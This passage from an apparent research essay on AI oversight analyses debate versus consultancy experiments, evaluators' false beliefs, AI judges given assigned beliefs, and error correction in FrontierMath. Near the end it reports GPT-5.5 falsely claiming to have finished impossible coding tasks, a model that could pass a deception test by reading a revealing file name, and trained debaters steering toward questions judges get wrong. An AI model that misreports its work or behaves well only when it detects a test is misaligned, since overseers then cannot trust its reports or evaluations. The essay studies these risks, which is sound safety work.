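| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 58 to 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 57 to 73 |

As in the COVID-19 study, debate didn't correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy did, but it reversed far fewer right ones. In this study each person judged only one case, so practice can't explain the difference. Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

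The debate group's initial accuracy was ten points lower than the consultancy group's, which makes debate look better than it was. A group with more wrong answers has more to correct and fewer right answers to lose. If the consultancy group had started at 41.3% and its members had changed their minds at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen by about six points. If the debate group had started at 51.3%, it would have gained about 12 points instead of 16. Debate still does better from either starting point, but by 10 to 14 points instead of 19.

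The debate group had also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return from an unlucky start. After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were right. A group that guessed would do at least that well about one time in 11. Carro and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that judges improved during the debate than that they could tell true statements from false ones afterwards.

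A false general belief didn't make errors noticeably harder to correct. Debate corrected 13 of 36 wrong answers (36%) among people who held a false general belief, compared with 6 of 18 (33%) among people whose general belief was true. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial difference. People with a false general belief ended up right only 44% of the time because so many had started out wrong.

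Judges' average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, and many had probably never thought about the question, so these weren't confident misconceptions. When Carro and colleagues split judges by initial confidence, the less confident ones gained about four points more than the others at every cutoff. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it adds only a little to the much clearer pattern in the COVID-19 sessions.

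Judges' confidence after the debate was a more useful sign of whether they were right. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61% of all judges were right after reading the debate, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident by that point. But only a minority were that confident, so an organisation that relied on their verdicts would need another way to decide the remaining cases.

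### Related claims

Someone who has really changed a general belief should also answer related questions better. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same technology. After the debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight.

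Participants got 50.6% of the first questions right and 58.4% of the second ones (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), so the second result could be due to guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was nearly the same as in the main debate experiment. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two experiments extends 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the benefit could have transferred fully or not at all. Nobody answered the second questions without reading a debate, so we can't rule out that they were easier.

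Even if this experiment had shown clear transfer, it would have been a simple kind. A reader who learns that Concorde carried passengers can work out that the accident could have involved a commercial flight. The analyst in the first section, by contrast, has to learn a principle about when to hold a variable constant and apply it to a report in which job grade doesn't appear. Neither study tested that kind of transfer or retested judges days or weeks later.

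### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted before and after reading it. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by each person's confidence. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy for human judges in the study.

Part of this gain is arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

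*p*² × (3 − 2*p*).

If three judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, it is right only 43% of the time. Voting exaggerates the judges' individual tendency. In this experiment, judges went from mostly wrong to mostly right, so groups improved more (19 points) than individuals did (13 points). After the debate, a weighted vote was only about four points more accurate than a single judge and required three times as many people. It was right in two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority was.

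Voting helps least where a misconception is widespread. Groups in which most members held the false general belief went from 19% right to 44% right with weighted votes, so they were still wrong more often than right. If a company's reviewers all learned the same mistaken principle in one statistics course, adding another reviewer from that course to the panel would not help.

In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and stayed at 62% after the discussion, while their confidence continued to rise. In the puzzle about Paul and Linda, by contrast, every group with at least one correct member found the right answer. A person who has solved that puzzle can show the others why the answer must be right, which isn't possible with a belief about whether Concorde flew passengers.

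### AI models that start with a false belief

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers would like AI models to judge debates too. Carro and colleagues gave several models a true or false general belief in their instructions and had them judge the same debates. The figures for human judges come from the main debate experiment.

| Judge | False belief: right before | False belief: right after | True belief: right before | True belief: right after |
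|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20% | 44% | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 27% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 8% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 14% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 33% | 81% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11% | 18% | 77% | 62% |

GPT-5.2 read the same debates in both conditions but moved towards whichever belief it had been given, becoming less accurate with a false belief and almost perfect with a true one. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same directions, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o became more accurate in both conditions. Even so, no model given a false belief ended up right more than a third of the time.

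These models probably did not have misconceptions in the sense that people do. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly before any debate and 90% afterwards, so it evidently had most of the relevant knowledge. The models were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if they saw strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat these two instructions as conflicting. A fall in accuracy may therefore mean that the model was following its assigned point of view more closely.

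The order of the arguments strongly affected the verdicts of the three small models at the bottom of the table. With a true general belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 95% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 29% when it spoke second.

Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results from AI judges with assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 opinions of their human judges, and it was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The results may differ from Carro's because opinions about vaccines and masks still let a model use its knowledge of a particular claim, whereas the false beliefs in Carro's study pointed directly to the wrong answer.

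When a panel consisted of copies of one AI model, its members tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. Requiring them to agree reduced the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas. This preliminary evidence suggests that adding copies of one model as judges helps little, because they are likely to share the same errors.

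### From two answers to a long report

Judges in both studies chose between two answers using a few short arguments. This makes corrections and reversals easy to count, but it leaves out most of what an evaluator does with a long technical output. The analyst with the payroll report has dozens of pages that may contain no serious flaw or several, rather than two statements of which exactly one is true. A critique of the report may also be right about one step but wrong about whether it matters.

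The errors also differed in kind, because a judge who is wrong about cloth masks or Concorde lacks a fact or has the wrong one, and a reliable reference would settle the question. Carro and colleagues say their questions are hard because the content is unfamiliar, rather than because they require several steps of reasoning. Having to understand a deep flaw might make correction harder, as it did with Newton's laws, but an evaluator who can follow the reasoning may be better at rejecting false critiques, as people were with the puzzle about Paul and Linda. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

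The consultant's role is also artificial, because researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time so that they can measure correction and harmful reversal equally well. A company wouldn't keep using a system that was wrong that often. Recchia and colleagues instead told people that the model was right most of the time, and used questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers before they talked to the model improved their accuracy where the model was wrong, but not overall. Those evaluators had seen the model's answer, which can become a prior belief, as the next section discusses.

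*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use of AI systems often resembles consultancy, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also cites experiments with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Evidence is easier to obscure in a long report than in a 100-word argument.

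*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a design closer to reviewing. A strong model gives its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, and a critic checks that answer for a weaker AI judge. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped in this study only when the models arguing were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where the critic did not have this advantage, debate had no effect.

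Researchers could measure the two rates for the kind of work in the first section by giving analysts complete reports, some of which contain a planted flaw that conflicts with a common principle. The analysts would record a verdict, their confidence and their reasons, and then read a critique that might be right or wrong. A month later, they would review new reports in which the same principle fails for a different variable.

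## How often a flaw contradicts what the evaluator already believes

An experiment with planted flaws can measure how often a critique succeeds when it contradicts a principle the evaluator believes in, but not how often such contradictions arise in ordinary work, because the researchers choose the flaws. If nearly all the flaws in real AI output are slips, a company that reviews such output needn't worry much about framework beliefs. If many resemble the analyst's problem with job grade, good critiques will often fail.

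### Three beliefs that a critique can contradict

When an evaluator has accepted an output, any critique of it contradicts her belief that the output is right. Some critiques also contradict a false belief about the subject, and some contradict a framework belief. The analyst with the payroll report might get any of these:

| Critique | What the analyst has to give up |
|---|---|
| "The code left out everyone hired after March." | Her belief that this report is right |
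| "The grade column shows people's current grade, not their grade before the course." | That belief, and a false belief about the data |
| "The course can change people's grade, so holding grade constant hides its effect." | That belief, and her principle that more controls are always fairer |

She can check the first critique by counting employees and the second by reading the file's documentation. She can't check the third in a similar way because it contradicts the principle she would use to judge it.

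Recent AI-written mathematics includes some very simple errors. OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. A reader who had accepted the papers had to give up only the belief that they were right, because nobody believes that a minus sign can be changed to a plus without justification.

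That belief can still be strong if the output has passed a check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations that OpenAI released with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean check wrongly believed that the computer had verified the paper's own proof.

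An evaluator's beliefs can also favour the critic. OpenAI has announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and a reviewer who shares that assumption will expect the disproof to contain a mistake. They will probably accept both correct and incorrect critiques of the disproof readily.

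### How to measure the frequency

None of the experiments described so far measured how often an evaluator has to give up each of these beliefs to confirm a flaw. Most couldn't have, because the researchers picked topics they expected people to be wrong about. Recchia and colleagues call for studies of whether extra time or computing power helps when the judge's prior belief is wrong, and such studies would first have to identify those cases.

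A direct measurement would start with real outputs whose flaws experts have confirmed. For each flaw, researchers would write down the key premise of the critique, such as "an analysis shouldn't hold constant something that the course can change". Before seeing the critique, evaluators would say whether they thought the premise was true and how sure they were. They would also judge one or two other cases that depend on the same premise, to help distinguish a framework belief from a single mistake. They would then read the critique and give a verdict on the output.

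Asking evaluators about the premise might itself alert them to the flaw. Researchers could hide the question among unrelated statements and ask it of only half the evaluators, to see whether the other half gave different verdicts. They would also need a sample of flaws that is representative rather than chosen for being instructive. With about 100 largely unrelated flaws, the estimated share that contradict evaluators' existing beliefs would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, and with 400, to within five.

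Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest two sources of suitable material, though for testing ways of supervising AI systems rather than for counting beliefs. One is work that a specialist can judge easily but other people can't, so the specialist supplies the right answer. The other is research completed after a model's training data ends, so the researchers have results that the model wasn't trained on.

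Both sources would miss the misconceptions that experts hold. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists thought light must travel through. A panel of physicists in 1870 wouldn't have marked a paper as flawed for assuming it. The measured share of flaws that contradict a framework belief would therefore be too low, and there is no obvious way to tell by how much.

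### Trusting a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew little about the subject but had good reason to believe the model. Their 106 participants, freelancers based in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Hardly anyone has a misconception about Lojban verbs. In one question, participants chose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word.

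Participants first rated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and rated the answers again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Finally, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and rated the answers a last time.

The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved further towards it when it was right. A calculation from the published averages for people who got no further help puts someone who started at 50% and moved by the average amount over the whole process at about 88% when the model was right and 78% when it was wrong. Participants paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer also became more confident in the model's errors.

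Many participants explained that they had found nothing against the model's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They suggest that participants may have become surer whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even those that had little to do with the error.

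Some rise in confidence is reasonable, however. Suppose an evaluator thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that her search would expose half of all wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 86%.

She would be reasoning correctly and would still become more confident in some wrong answers. Her mistake would be to overestimate how often her search exposes a wrong answer. If it would expose only one in ten, finding nothing should raise her confidence only to about 77%. The experiment shows that people with 20 minutes and a search engine often failed to find the flaw, but not how much of the rise in confidence was reasonable in this sense.

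GPT-4 gave half of the participants six questions to research to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This guidance made no detectable difference overall. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. In the first wave of the experiment the guided group did slightly worse (72% against 74%), and in the second there was no reliable difference (75% against 74%).

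For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% among those it had marked as high priority. A participant typically had two or three useful suggestions out of six and no way to tell which ones. The result suggests that telling an evaluator where to look is a poor substitute for telling her what is wrong. It isn't evidence that critiques don't work, because a critique that states the flaw would have spared participants this search.

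Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, as well as either group did. Scores in the group without guidance had a standard deviation of only four points. If each participant had been right or wrong independently on each question, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about six points, so most of them were probably giving the model's answer most of the time. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing any AI answer. This group averaged 73%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and its two best members beat all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to support a general claim, but the result fits the idea that seeing the answer made people's judgements more alike.

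In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering. Each of them had one question to which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 (38%) got that question right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant had either noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. Those 40 participants managed without a critique, but their method wouldn't work on a model that makes the same mistake every time it is asked.

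### When the evaluator knows better

Evaluators sometimes catch an error because they hold a true belief that the model lacks. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than people or the model did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of a simpler explanation, which is that participants already knew some things the model didn't.

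On exam questions about factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people presumably ask more about questions they find hard. A second set of questions covered long stories that participants had no time to read, so nobody could have answered from memory. On these questions, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

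If this explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models learn more of what their evaluators know. The analyst may now catch a report that gives the wrong year for a change in pay scales, because she remembers the right one. A better model won't make that mistake, and its remaining flaws will more often concern points on which she has no opinion or the wrong one.

### Errors that experts had missed

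Specialists also sometimes approve flawed work in their own field. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard problems that tests AI models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had expert mathematicians review every problem. When it had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correction.

In May 2026, a notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to review them thoroughly before it published new scores. It made its changes a month later, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists them. The original totals below are calculated from the counts in that changelog.

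| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The AI-assisted review led to corrections or removals about eight times as often as the earlier second reviews. Epoch AI may have applied a stricter standard in 2026, but a difference this large suggests the human reviewers had missed most of the errors.

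Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which sounds more like slips than misconceptions about mathematics. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a mathematician who is shown the error can usually redo the calculation. Most of these flaws probably contradicted only the author's belief that the problem was right. However, Epoch AI doesn't break the errors down by type, so this is a guess based on that description and the form of the answers.

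It also doesn't report how readily the authors accepted the flags or how many flags the reviewers rejected, so we can't calculate a correction rate or a harmful reversal rate. The 42% may also leave out the flaws that matter most here. If a flag contradicted something an author and a reviewer both firmly believed, they could have dismissed it as a false alarm and left the problem unchanged in the benchmark.

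The errors had also affected the evaluation of AI models. Every model scored higher on the corrected problems, and the rankings were similar. Presumably some correct answers hadn't matched the old answer key. Anyone who checked a model's work against that key would have confidently rejected them, since the key came from experts and had passed review.

### Why the frequency is not fixed

Even a careful measurement of today's outputs might not hold for long, because AI systems learn from what their evaluators accept. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving described one version of this problem in debate, where two AI systems break a large question into small ones that a human judge can answer.

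Asking the judge several times and taking the most common answer can correct random errors, but not a misconception, which produces the same wrong answer each time. Irving therefore assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. He lets Bob, the debater who disputes a claim, choose up to that share of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. Alice, who defends the claim, should win only if her argument survives these changes. If it does, she can't have won because of the judge's errors, since Bob could have corrected them all.

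How often a flaw contradicts an evaluator's beliefs depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 questions in a year of ordinary work and gets 20 wrong, all about variables that shouldn't be held constant, for an error rate of 2%. A debater that has learned which arguments win might steer half of its debates towards questions of that kind. She would then be wrong about half the time, though her beliefs haven't changed. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters end up asking, and warns that a low error rate on the normal questions doesn't make a debate safe. Researchers can observe what trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume a limit on the judge's errors for either set of questions.

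Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could check the value of ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would give some idea of the judge's error rate. He also suggested raising ε until the procedure stops producing useful work and then lowering it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by whether the procedure stays useful and not by whether it is safe. The expert team is the better option, but it can't expose a misconception that its members share.

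Dai also worried that Bob would have too much power. Suppose the judge can tell whether any computer program will ever stop running, and Alice correctly claims that a particular program will. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could replace the judge's answer to every relevant question while staying within his limit, and Alice would lose. Similarly, a reviewer's low overall error rate should do little to reassure someone with a single report on a single topic, because all of the reviewer's errors may be on that topic.

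Bowkis, Irving and colleagues argue that training AI agents to do AI safety research using human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. This can happen outside a debate, and even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose an agent's reports contain 100 flaws, 20 of which contradict a false belief that reviewers hold. Reviewers catch only 20% of those 20 flaws but 80% of the rest, and each round of training removes the flaws they caught.

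| | Flaws that contradict no false belief | Flaws that contradict a false belief | Share that contradict one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one round | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 3 | 13 | 80% |

The number of flaws in the reports falls from 100 to 16, but four out of five of the remaining flaws now contradict something the reviewers believe. A reviewer who noticed only that she was finding fewer mistakes would have good reason to trust the agent more, just as critiques of its work were becoming harder for her to accept.

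Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make errors that no human would make, and these would lower the share of flaws that contradict what the evaluator already believes. Reviewers may miss such errors because it doesn't occur to them to look. For example, an agent might test a model for deception using a file whose name reveals the purpose of the test, so the model could behave well only because it had read the name. A reviewer who hadn't thought of this would probably see the problem as soon as someone mentioned it. A good critique helps most with flaws like this, which are hard to find but easy to confirm.

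Flaws in a shared framework are at the other extreme. In one example, ten papers each provide evidence that an AI system is safe, and together they look convincing. But all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If a critic disputes that theory, checking the papers one by one won't help the reviewer. She has to reconsider the theory itself, which she may well believe too. There may also be arguments that no human reviewer can follow, in which case her prior beliefs hardly matter.

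Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument about where training leads but don't measure how far it has gone. They acknowledge that many errors in AI-generated research are still relatively easy to catch. They cite a test in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, a claim that a reviewer can refute by running the code. The sign error in OpenAI's preprints was also a simple mistake. So the share of flaws that contradict an evaluator's false belief about the subject may be fairly low today, but their argument is a reason to expect it to rise wherever training relies on human approval.

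### What the frequency does to the number of flaws confirmed

The effect of such a rise depends on how much harder these flaws are to confirm. Let *q* be the share of flaws that meet a contrary belief about the subject, *a* the share of the other flaws that evaluators confirm after reading a correct critique, and *b* the share they confirm when they do hold a contrary belief. Then

confirmed share = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

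Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for critiques of AI output. To illustrate, we can use the correction rates from the debates about COVID-19 claims, which were 61.5% for judges with low initial confidence and 33.3% for judges with strong confidence. The last column shows what would happen if evaluators never gave up a contrary belief.

| Share of flaws that meet a contrary belief (*q*) | Confirmed if *b* = 33.3% | Confirmed if *b* = 0 |
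|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 49% |
| 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 80% | 39% | 12% |

With the borrowed rates, evaluators would confirm 56% of flaws at *q* = 20% and 39% at *q* = 80%. These figures aren't predictions. The debate judges rated their confidence in a verdict, not in the premise of a critique, and a judge with low confidence may still have held a mild contrary belief. The judges also heard an opponent argue for the wrong answer, which a critique alone doesn't include. The 61.5% comes from only 26 sessions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 78%. Most importantly, the judges were wrong about single facts. The last column would be a better guide for evaluators who hold on to a framework belief as firmly as Chinn and Brewer's students did after reading about relativity.

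The formula also holds *a* and *b* fixed while *q* changes, though training that favours the flaws reviewers resist most would probably lower *b* too. It counts only real flaws, so it leaves out correct verdicts that evaluators give up because of a mistaken critique.

The formula can still help decide where to spend effort. Suppose better explanations of principles raised *b* by ten points. At *q* = 20%, evaluators would confirm only two more flaws in every 100. Making ordinary critiques clearer would be more useful, since raising *a* by ten points would add eight. At *q* = 80%, these figures are reversed.
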